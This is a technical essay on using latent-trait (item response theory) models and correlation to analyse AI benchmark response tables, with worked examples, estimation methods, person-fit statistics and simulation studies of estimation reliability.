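# Latent-trait models and pairwise correlation for profiling AI models across evaluation items

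## Response tables, average scores and latent traits

Latent-trait models are statistical models that explain a respondent's answers to many questions using a small number of unobserved quantities, such as mathematical ability or a left-right political leaning. They come from educational testing, where an examiner may want to compare pupils who sat different papers. Political scientists built similar models to place legislators along a line based on their recorded votes. Both fields use a table with a row for each person and a column for each question or vote, and an evaluation of AI models produces a table of the same shape. Pairwise correlation needs fewer assumptions than latent-trait models. It measures how closely two columns or two rows of the table vary together, which gives a check on whether one quantity could explain all the answers.

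A *response table* has one row per AI model and one column per *item*, meaning a single question, prompt or statement. Each cell holds the score of one answer. Every AI evaluation produces such a table, according to Stanford's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement. Real tables are large and can have far more columns than rows. The table for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in fourteen subjects, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. On SWE-bench Verified, where systems repair faults in real software, each row stands for a language model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that lets it search files and run code, so the score belongs to the pair. The table for LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, is only 88.8% full because older models were tested on just the 713 or 880 problems that existed at the time. The empty cells therefore belong to the older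 models, which tend to be weaker.

### Reading a small table

The data in the table below are invented. A 1 means that the model answered correctly in columns A to C, refused to write a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords) in column D, and agreed with the statement "Rich countries should admit more refugees" in column E.

| Model | A. Sum | B. Word problem | C. Proof | D. Phishing request | E. Refugee statement | Average |
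|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Birch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Elm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share of 1s | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | |

A row gives one model's profile. Ash solves all the mathematics, refuses the phishing request and disagrees about refugees. A column describes an item. Only Ash manages the proof, so the proof is hard for this group, while the sum in column A is so easy that it doesn't distinguish between the models. Evaluators often drop such items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks (published sets of test items). They dropped unanswered items and those on which all the models scored alike, which cut the collection from 5,255 items to 5,067.

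The last column is the score a leaderboard would report. Ash and Birch tie at 0.8, although Birch cannot write the proof and makes up the lost point by holding an opinion about refugees. The tie is misleading because column E, which records that opinion, should not be added to the other columns.

### Items with a right answer, and items without

A mathematics problem has a correct answer, but for a harmful request someone has to decide that a good model should refuse. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) codes a safe response as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, and describes the resulting score as a summary of safety-aligned behaviour rather than a measure of correctness against a ground truth. For both kinds of item, a higher score means better performance by the standards of whoever wrote the benchmark.

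Benchmarks can also reward opposite behaviors. In the collection that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, a 1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, generally means that the model refused, while a 1 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, means that it answered. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard.

On policy and moral questions, a higher score means only that an answer is closer to the end of the scale that the evaluator labelled with the larger number. If the evaluator had coded column E the other way, with 1 for disagreement, Ash's average would rise to 1.0, Birch's would fall to 0.6, and Elm, at 0.6, would overtake Cedar, at 0.4, even though no model had changed its answers. So every item needs a stated direction before anyone combines it with other items. Even then, the sum of a set of stance items measures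 where a model leans, not how good it is.

Researchers reverse the scoring of some items. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, offers five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and re-codes items where necessary so that the scale runs in the same political direction throughout. Personality questionnaires deliberately include items that need reversing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give the example of neuroticism, the tendency to worry. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards the trait, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. A scale needs both kinds of item to distinguish an anxious respondent from one who agrees with everything.

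### The correlation coefficient

The correlation coefficient, written r, measures how two columns move together on a scale from −1 to +1. It is +1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. A value's deviation is its difference from its column's average. The coefficient is the sum of the row-by-row products of the two columns' deviations, divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations.

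The deviations in column B are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, and those in column E are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their products add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.87 gives r = 0.58. This is an *item correlation*, a correlation between two items across models. The same calculation on two rows gives a *model correlation*, between two models across items. Column A's correlation with any other column is undefined because its deviations are all zero. Four models are far too few to support a conclusion, because a single answer can change r a lot. If Ash had agreed about refugees, as Birch and Cedar did, columns B and E would match exactly and r would be 1.

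Reversing the coding of column E turns a correlation of 0.58 into −0.58, so we can't interpret the sign of a correlation without knowing the coding. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a position for each model on each benchmark and correlated the results across 134 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Each correlated with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.77 and −0.67. Because we know how the benchmarks were scored, we can tell that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. If the benchmarks had scored every refusal as 1, the same behaviour would have produced positive correlations.

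Correlations can show which items run together and which run against each other, but not which end of each scale is which, because reversing the scoring of two items leaves the correlation between them unchanged. Direction depends on what an item means, so it has to be set by reading the item. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), which pools surveys of people, reports results for three methods of setting direction. Correlating each item with related items from its own survey gave the right direction 29% of the time, and a mechanical rule for reading the answer labels got 6 of 23 items right. Having a language model read the wording of the scale worked, matching the hand coding on 52 of 56 items.

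### Latent traits and what they assume

Averages and correlations describe models' answers. Claiming that an underlying trait explains those answers goes a step further. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, use a thermometer to illustrate the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. An accuracy of 86% on a benchmark is also a score, but nobody understands equally well what raises it.

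A *latent trait* may be that missing part. It is an unobserved quantity assumed to influence an AI model's answers to many items. Each AI model has a *position* on the trait, written θ, which is usually called ability when the items have correct answers. Latent-trait models estimate θ from the pattern of answers. The most common one, the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), gives each item its own difficulty and sharpness.

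The argument for doing this with machines predates today's language models. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, argued for measuring abilities as well as performance on tasks, and his earlier lecture text, *AI Evaluation* (2014), sets out the reasoning. A chess program does one job, so a test of that job is enough. But an assistant or a household robot will meet tasks that nobody listed in advance, so he argued that evaluators need to know about its abilities, which he defined as properties that let an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. He acknowledged that methods for this were at a very early stage. General-purpose systems are now the usual systems to evaluate, which strengthens his case for measuring abilities, though it doesn't show that any particular set of items measures an ability.

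Whether θ means anything depends on four assumptions.

The first assumption is that a single trait explains most of the differences in how models score. A mathematics test made of long word problems breaks this assumption because it also tests reading, so two models with equal mathematical ability but different reading ability will score differently. Nobody expects the assumption to hold exactly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), which tested 24 language models on formal proofs, treats it as good enough when one factor dominates and little systematic variation remains after accounting for each model's position on that factor.

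The chance of the scored answer must also rise steadily with position on the trait. For example, the better a model is at algebra, the more likely it must be to solve a given equation. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge across languages, lists this among its assumptions and calls it monotonicity. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a model with a higher θ then has a higher predicted chance on every item, which rules out a generally weaker model having a real advantage on a few of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, treat a negative or non-monotonic relation between an item and the rest of the benchmark as a practical warning sign that the item may be at fault, and a faulty answer key is one possible cause. Stance items can violate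 the assumption without being faulty, since people who want lower taxes and people who want higher taxes both reject "Taxes should stay as they are".

*Local independence* means that, once we know a model's position, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. Two questions about the same passage usually violate this, since a model that misread the passage will tend to miss both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that giving a language model each item afresh, with no memory of the last, doesn't remove the dependence, because it comes from what the items share. In one of their proof-writing tasks, the problems came in families with a common hidden structure, so a model would tend to solve many or fail many problems in a family depending on whether it had the right trick. They fitted a separate statistical model to each family they analysed.

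The fourth assumption, *measurement invariance*, is that an item relates to the trait in the same way for every group, language or wording. Translating a word problem from English into Bengali, for example, should not make it harder for models of equal mathematical ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists invariance among the conditions that an ability estimate must meet but does not meet automatically. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits 53 response tables separately, one for each language of a mathematics test and one for each pairing of language and subject area in a knowledge test, so an item's difficulty can differ between languages. *The Masked Advantage* instead keeps each item's difficulty fixed and attributes any difference between languages to the AI model's position on the trait. This makes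 languages simple to compare, but it assumes that an item is equally difficult in every language.

Invariance is even less certain between people and machines. Hernández-Orallo recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. The program worked by recognising types of question that Sanghi and Dowe had already seen, and they insisted that it was not intelligent. Its scores did not measure what the same items measure in people.

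### Three questions to test

Jiang and colleagues cite the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which anyone who reports a single score should show that the items together measure one thing. Benchmark publishers rarely release the item-level answers needed to check this for AI models.

An average score also loses information about which answers a model gave. Two models with the same accuracy may solve different problems, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note. On stance items, opposed answers can cancel out and make the average look moderate.

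The hardest question is whether the trait exists outside the test. Truong and Koyejo adopt a strict standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the answers. A good statistical fit does not establish that. In a rival account, the network model, separate skills support one another directly without a common cause, and "reasoning ability" is only our summary of those skills. Truong and Koyejo concede that researchers often cannot distinguish between the two accounts using data.

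Some data can at least count against a trait, as the neuroticism items show. Meyer and colleagues compared each respondent's average agreement with the worried statements and with the calm ones, before reverse-scoring any items. Across 20,993 people the two averages correlated at −0.82, as expected if people differ in how much they worry. Across 56 language models the correlation was +0.68. Models that agreed more with the worried statements also agreed more with the calm ones, so the differences between models came mostly from a tendency to choose one end of the scale. On a questionnaire with only worried statements, that tendency would have looked like neuroticism.

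## How item response models estimate a position

An item response model gives the chance of each answer at each position on a trait. In the 2PL, the chance that an AI model gives the scored answer to an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the AI model's position, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, P is 0.5, so difficulty is a point on the same scale as position.

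Plotted against θ, P follows an S-shaped curve. Changing b slides the curve left or right, and changing a makes it steeper or flatter. If an item has b = 1 and a = 1, an AI model at θ = 0 has a 27% chance of solving it and one at θ = 2 has a 73% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 12% and 88%. An item with a = 0 has a flat curve and provides no information about position. If a is negative, the curve falls, so AI models higher on the trait are less likely to give the scored answer. The same curve follows from assumptions about how people choose between options, which is why it suits votes and opinions too.

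The meaning of P is less obvious for a machine than for a person. Truong and Koyejo point out that people may answer the same question differently on different occasions, but a language model at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, often gives exactly the same answer each time. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that a typo or a synonym in the prompt can still change the output. For an AI model whose answers never vary, P is easier to interpret as the share of correct answers it would give across many items with the same a and b.

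### Simpler and richer versions

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every item the same discrimination:

P = σ(θ − b).

A one-parameter model estimates one number per item instead of two, which helps when few AI models have answered many items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, chose a version of it for this reason. They had 17 language models grade students' short science answers, treating each answer as one item. Many answers were to the same question, which can violate local independence, so they added a term for how well each model graded each question.

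The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The new number, c, is the chance that a very weak AI model gets the item right. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it might be about 0.25. With c at 0.25, an AI model whose position equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success, halfway between 25% and 100%.

A multidimensional model has several traits:

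P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where d is the item's overall easiness. A long word problem might have one discrimination for mathematics and another for reading. Because the terms add up, strong reading can compensate for weaker mathematics. The price is many more numbers to estimate. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tried to fit a multidimensional model to 71 language models and 1,100 medical questions, but the estimates were unstable. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of eleven medical topics instead.

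### A worked example with three items

Suppose we know the parameters of three items. The easy item has a = 1 and b = −1, the medium item has a = 1 and b = 0, and the hard item has a = 2 and b = 1. Two AI models each score two out of three. One solves the easy and medium items (response pattern 1,1,0), and the other solves the medium and hard items (0,1,1).

Under local independence, we can multiply the probabilities of the separate answers, so the likelihood of the pattern 1,1,0 at a position θ is P(easy) × P(medium) × (1 − P(hard)). This is 32% at θ = 0, 37% at θ = 0.52 and 10% at θ = 2. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the position where the likelihood peaks, here about 0.52.

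We don't need to search for the peak by trial and error. Write x = 1 for a correct answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. Under the 2PL, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = θ·Σax − Σabx − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b))).

At the peak the slope with respect to θ is zero, which gives

Σax = Σa·P(θ).

The left side adds up the discriminations of the items that the AI model solved. The right side is the total expected for an AI model at θ. For the response pattern 1,1,0, the left side is 1 + 1 = 2, and the right side reaches 2 at θ ≈ 0.52. For 0,1,1, the left side is 1 + 2 = 3, and the right side reaches 3 at θ ≈ 1.31.

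In the formula for log L, the answers and θ appear together only in the term θ·Σax. So once we know the discriminations, the answers affect the 2PL estimate only through Σax, a weighted total in which each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. The table gives the estimate for every possible pattern of answers. Its last column adds a prior, which the next part explains.

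| Items solved | Weighted total Σax | Maximum-likelihood θ | θ with a normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −∞ | −0.87 |
| Easy only, or medium only | 1 | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| Easy and medium, or hard only | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Easy and hard, or medium and hard | 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| All three | 4 | +∞ | 1.17 |

An AI model that solves only the hard item gets the same estimated position as one that solves only the other two, because the hard item has twice the discrimination of each of the others. The hard item's difficulty doesn't affect the weights. If its b were −3 instead of 1, all the estimates would change, but the same response patterns would still tie.

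Difficulty alone doesn't make a correct answer count for more, although people often explain the method that way. In the general formula that Sinharay (2026) uses in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, an item's weight is the slope of its curve divided by P(1 − P). Under the 2PL this is a, so difficulty has no effect on the weight. Under the 3PL it is a(P − c)/(P(1 − c)), which shrinks as an item gets harder, because a correct answer to a very hard item may well be a guess. With c = 0.25, an item whose σ term is 0.9 has a weight of 0.97a, and one whose σ term is 0.1 has a weight of 0.31a. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which used the 3PL, describes two language models that both scored 0.833 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, but had estimated positions of 1.2 and 0.6. The higher-placed model did better on the harder items, and Li and colleagues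 argue that correct answers to difficult items are strong evidence of high ability. Since difficulty can't produce this gap by itself, the gap has to come from the other item parameters, and Li and colleagues report that the harder items were also more discriminating.

If all three items had a discrimination of 1, as in the Rasch model, both AI models with two correct answers would have an estimated position of about 0.80. Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch model the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, so ranking AI models by accuracy loses none of it. When discriminations differ, ranking by accuracy does lose some of that information.

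### Estimating the items as well

In practice we have to estimate the item parameters from the same table. The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, finds the positions and item parameters that make the whole table most probable. For the Rasch model, a computer can start with every θ and b at zero and predict each cell. It then raises θ for each AI model that solved more items than predicted, and raises b for each item that fewer AI models solved than predicted. It repeats this until the numbers barely change.

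This method estimates each position from a limited number of answers, and errors in the positions bias the item estimates. Adding more AI models doesn't remove the bias, because each one adds another uncertain position. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice when a benchmark has more than about 100 items. AI evaluations tend to have many items and few AI models, so the item estimates are less reliable than the positions. Cong and colleagues found that estimates of grading ability from two halves of the student answers correlated at 0.996 on one dataset, while estimates of difficulty from two halves of the 17 graders correlated at 0.79.

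Conditional maximum likelihood estimates the items' difficulties without knowing any AI model's position θ. Among AI models that solved, say, two items out of three, the probability that they solved a particular two depends only on the items' difficulties. This method works only for the Rasch model.

Marginal maximum likelihood also works for the 2PL and 3PL. It treats the positions as draws from a population, usually a normal distribution, and averages the likelihood over that population. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximization (EM), first computes the probability of each position on a grid for each AI model, given the model's answers and the current item parameters. It then updates the item parameters and repeats both steps. For the Rasch model, the update chooses each difficulty so that the expected number of correct answers to the item equals the observed number. The marginal likelihood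 never decreases between rounds, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum.

Treating AI models as a population is questionable. Pupils belong to a population that exists apart from the exam, but the population of AI models is whichever ones researchers choose to evaluate, as Truong and Koyejo note. Li and colleagues removed AI models below the 0.1st percentile of ability, partly to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution.

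EM can also fail numerically. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a widely used program, on six benchmarks with 2,211 language models each, and it failed to converge on the four with the most items. They attribute this to the data language models produce, in which nearly all models may solve an item or nearly all may fail it.

An AI model that solves all three items in the example has no finite maximum-likelihood position, since a higher θ always makes a perfect score more probable. We can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, a distribution that describes which positions are plausible before we see the answers. The last column of the table uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gives the most probable position after combining the prior with the answers. The perfect score then gives 1.17. The other estimates also move towards zero, and the gap between the patterns 1,1,0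 and 0,1,1 shrinks from 0.79 to 0.46. With hundreds of items the prior matters much less, except when the score is close to perfect or zero. Cong and colleagues got the same effect by adding a penalty for large values of θ and b.

### Fixing the origin, unit and direction

Even a perfect table can't fully determine the scale, because P depends only on the product a(θ − b). The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every position and every difficulty, if we double every θ and b and halve every a, or if we reverse the signs of all three. So the analyst has to choose where zero is, how large a unit is and which direction is positive.

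Luo and colleagues set the mean of θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, as is common, so θ = 1.31 means 1.31 standard deviations above the average of the AI models in the study. If the researchers add many stronger AI models and refit with the same convention, the estimates for the original AI models will fall even though those models have not got worse. Comparing two separate fits requires some AI models or items in common. Li and colleagues calibrated blocks of items separately and could then put them on one scale because every AI model had answered every item.

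The Rasch model fixes discrimination at 1, which sets the unit, so we estimate the spread of the positions instead of choosing it. In multidimensional models, we can also rotate the axes without changing any prediction.

To set the direction of the scale, Qu and colleagues require every discrimination a to be zero or positive, so that a higher θ never lowers the chance of a correct answer. This is reasonable for mathematics, but an item with a wrong answer key, which might otherwise get a negative discrimination, will tend to get a value of zero and look merely uninformative. The constraint is a mistake for opinions, because agreeing with one statement often goes with rejecting another. For opinion items, it is better to fix the sign of a for one item whose meaning is clear and estimate the other signs from the data.

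### Item information and adaptive tests

Fisher information measures how much an answer tells us about a position. For a 2PL item it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is highest when P is 0.5, where it equals a²/4, and falls when the item is too easy or too hard for the AI model. In the example, the hard item gives 1.00 units of information at θ = 1 and the easy item gives about 0.10. At θ = −1, the easy item gives 0.25 and the hard one gives 0.07, so a sharp item isn't always the best one to ask.

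Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For the AI models at 0.52 and 1.31, the standard errors are about 0.92 and 0.93. The two estimates are only 0.79 apart, so three items give no good reason to think the models really differ.

Because we can calculate an item's information before asking it, we can choose items that suit each AI model. Li and colleagues built ATLAS, a system that does this with items calibrated in advance. It starts from θ = 0 and an item of similar difficulty. After each answer, it updates the estimate, finds the five most informative items left and picks one of them at random. It asks at least 30 items, then stops when the standard error falls to a chosen limit or when it has asked 500. With a limit of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a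 test of predicting how everyday situations continue.

The saving is large, but the stated precision is probably overstated. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, which 41 items can provide only if their discriminations are typically around 3 or more. If the errors were normal with a standard error of 0.1, the short-test estimate would differ from the full-test position by about 0.08 on average. Li and colleagues report an average difference of 0.157. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, the average difference was 0.064, which is consistent with a standard error of 0.1. Adaptive tests also depend on old calibrations, and different items may be hard for newer AI models.

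Arkoudas and Batzoglou use information for another purpose, to rate how well whole tasks separate AI models within a chosen range of ability.

### Person fit

Two AI models can have the same estimated position even though one has a much less plausible pattern of answers. *Person fit* measures how plausible a respondent's pattern is, given its estimated position. In the example, solving only the easy and medium items and solving only the hard item both give θ = 0.52. At that position, the first pattern has a 37% chance and the second has a 1.9% chance. Difficulty had no effect on the weights, but it affects these probabilities through the term Σabx.

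A common statistic is l_z. It takes the log-likelihood of the pattern, subtracts the value we would expect at that position and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = Σ(x − P)·log(P/(1 − P)) / √(Σ P(1 − P)[log(P/(1 − P))]²).

An unexpected answer, such as failing an item with P = 0.9 or solving one with P = 0.1, lowers the numerator. The pattern 1,1,0 has an l_z of 0.96, and solving only the hard item gives −2.96. Large negative values indicate misfit, as *Careless responding detection revisited* explains. The calculation is the same with more items, and a real test needs far more than three.

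Sinharay explains that l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, even on long tests, because we calculate it at a position estimated to fit the same answers. Many users have nevertheless compared it with a standard normal distribution, in which only 2.5% of values fall below the usual cut-off of −1.96. As a result, this cut-off catches too few odd patterns. A corrected version, l_z*, divides by a smaller standard deviation. The size of the correction depends on the items and the position. In the example, it hardly changes the variance at a position of 0.52 but roughly halves it at 1.31.

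A low value doesn't identify its cause. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions as possible causes on a mathematics test. An AI model that had seen some of the hard questions in training could produce the same kind of pattern. A normal value doesn't rule out problems either. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that l_z is by construction most sensitive to random answering and less sensitive to patterns such as straightlining, which is giving the same reply to every question. This is a serious gap for questionnaires given to language models, because Meyer and colleagues found that the models tend to choose one end of the scale.

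### Whether to drop the items that do not fit

Researchers disagree about what to do when items have different discriminations. Followers of Rasch treat equal discrimination as a requirement for measurement, so they remove items that don't meet it. Other item response theorists keep the items and fit a 2PL or 3PL model.

The Rasch school's main argument is that a comparison between two respondents shouldn't depend on which items they answered, a property Rasch called specific objectivity. In his model, an AI model one unit above another has 2.7 times the odds of success on every item. Under the 2PL, the ratio is 2.7 for the medium item in the example and 7.4 for the hard one. The order of difficulty can change too, since the curves of these two items cross at θ = 2 and the "hard" item is easier above that point. The Rasch school argues that items whose order of difficulty depends on who is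 answering are not measuring one thing.

Their opponents reply that a statistical model should describe the data. Real items differ in how sharply they separate respondents, no data set fits perfectly, and discarding items loses information. On this view, the crossing curves are a fact about the items, and a model without them is less accurate.

Part of the dispute can be tested. Researchers using Erling Andersen's method split respondents into high and low scorers and estimate the item difficulties separately in each group. If the Rasch model holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. Another check, the infit statistic, compares how far answers stray from the model's predictions with how far they should stray under the model. A value of 1 is normal, and lower values mean the answers are too predictable.

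However, good fit within one group can be misleading. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had a language model answer 14 survey items in the role of many different people, and checked the answers against Rasch scales calibrated on humans. Infit for twelve of the items was between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for people. Calibrating the scale on the language model's own answers removed the low infit but spread out the item difficulties. This is expected because the Rasch model fixes every discrimination at 1, so extra sharpness shared by all the items can only show up as a wider scale.

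Luo and colleagues took a middle course, dropping questions that were only weakly related to the main dimension of their topic and then letting the discriminations of the rest vary. This left 645 of the original 1,100 questions. The 2PL predicted 83.3% of unseen answers correctly with the screened questions and 81.2% with the full set. This is weak evidence for screening, because the remaining questions may just be easier to predict. Screening also removed 69 of the 100 questions on communication skills, and a score based on the other 31 may not cover what a medical examiner means by communication.

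Truong and Koyejo recommend checking whether the Rasch model fits and using a more complex model only when it doesn't. That seems right for choosing a model, and most leaderboards that rank by accuracy would benefit from the check. Dropping badly fitting items is harder to justify in AI evaluation than in exam writing, where an examiner can replace one algebra question with another. If an item tests whether an AI model will help with a specific dangerous task, evaluators need the result even when the item fits badly with the others, and they can report it separately.

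## Simulation studies of estimates from few models

A school exam may have thousands of pupils and forty questions, so thousands of answers go into estimating each question's difficulty and discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that AI evaluations have many more items and far fewer respondents. A 2PL for the MMLU-Pro table has 24,514 item parameters, and only 48 answers bear directly on each item's difficulty and discrimination.

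The table below compares how much Fisher information MMLU-Pro and an invented exam provide about an ordinary item (a = 1, b = 0) and about a respondent at θ = 0. The calculations assume that positions and difficulties are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and that every item has a discrimination of 1.

| Response table | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination | Standard error of position |
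|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pupils, 40 questions | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 48 AI models, 12,257 questions | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

These standard errors are best cases, because those for the item assume that we already know every model's position, and the one for the position assumes that we already know every item. Even so, with 48 AI models, an item whose true discrimination is 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to 0.1 would take about 700 models, or more if many are near-duplicates. Adding questions doesn't help, because each new question adds its own unknown parameters. Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. Takayama and Shimizu explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries may reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't create another independent respondent.

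### Items that split the models perfectly

With few models, the estimate of an item's discrimination, a, may not be finite. Suppose four AI models have positions of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two stronger ones solve an item that the two weaker ones fail. If the item's difficulty is 0, the likelihood of these answers is 26% when a = 1, 48% when a = 2, 85% when a = 5 and 99% when a = 10. The likelihood keeps rising towards 100% as a increases, so no finite value of a maximises it.

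The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a shows why:

d(log L)/da = Σ(x − P)(θ − b).

x − P and θ − b are both positive for the two models that solved the item and both negative for the two that failed, so all four products are positive. The slope therefore can't be zero, and a larger a always fits better. The difficulty is uncertain too, because a nearly vertical curve fits equally well anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

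This can happen with an ordinary item. An item with a true discrimination of 1 and a true difficulty of 0 has a 57% chance of splitting these four models perfectly, meaning that only the strongest one, two or three solve it. For items of middling difficulty, a perfect split is less likely in a larger group. But an item that only the top model solves splits a group of any size perfectly, and a hard benchmark can have many such items.

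One inflated discrimination can distort other estimates. Positions under the 2PL depend on the weighted total Σax, so an item with an estimated discrimination of 20 counts as much as twenty items with a discrimination of 1. Adaptive tests make the problem worse. An item's maximum information is a²/4, so a program that selects informative items will favour those whose discriminations are overestimated by chance. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) argues more generally that choosing items from a single set of estimates ignores their uncertainty.

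### Testing the estimation tools

In a simulation, researchers choose the true parameter values, generate artificial answers from them and check whether a method recovers those values. With real data, it is hard to tell how wrong the estimates are because nobody knows the true values.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response tables under three common item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies across 18,000 conditions, checking whether each tool could handle the table at all and how reliable its results were for rankings, predicted performance and the items.

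Two of the tools were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over a population of positions, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples of all the unknown parameters in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and the priors. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) describes the usual algorithm for marginal maximum likelihood as very fast on small and medium datasets. MCMC can require a great deal of computation, which grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns.

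The other two tools were variational inference and a neural network. Variational inference approximates the full distribution of plausible parameter values with a simpler one, often a separate normal distribution for each parameter, fitted as closely as possible. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses it to analyse AI agents' results on tasks, because a direct joint maximum-likelihood fit is fragile when the data are unbalanced. The neural network, from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is "pseudo-Siamese", meaning that it has two parallel branches with separate weights, one for AI models and one for items. It estimates each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate, plus a ceiling on how often even a very strong model succeeds.

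Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found that classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators can handle the size, but their conclusions about items and rankings can be unreliable when there are few AI models or the models' abilities aren't normally distributed.

The shape of the distribution matters because an evaluation may include a cluster of small models, a cluster of leading ones and almost nothing between them. The answers then show the chance of success at two places on an item's curve but not how the curve rises between them, so many combinations of difficulty and discrimination fit about equally well. This makes it harder to tell whether one item discriminates more than another, or to predict how a model in the gap will perform. Predictions for other models in the same clusters are less affected, because those combinations give similar probabilities there.

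The risk to rankings is a good reason to compare them with rankings by plain accuracy, which needs no item estimates. If a 2PL ranks a small group of models differently from accuracy, the evaluator should check which items cause the difference and how many models the discrimination estimates for those items depend on.

### Averages when answers are missing

Accuracy is a poor way to compare models that have answered different items. Suppose a strong system (θ = 2) attempts only hard items (b = 1), and a weak system (θ = −0.5) attempts only easy ones (b = −1.5). If every item has discrimination a = 1, both systems have an expected score of 73%. Kang (2026) uses this example in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* to explain why averages can mislead, and runs simulations to measure how misleading they are.

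Kang simulated four kinds of evaluation and ranked the systems in each by average score and with a 2PL. Kang then compared both rankings with the true ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. In the three incomplete tables, Kang deliberately gave a mediocre system only easy tests and an excellent one mostly or only hard tests. The figures below are averages over 20 simulated datasets.

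| Simulated evaluation | Cells filled | Gap between easiest and hardest item | Rank correlation, averages | Rank correlation, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

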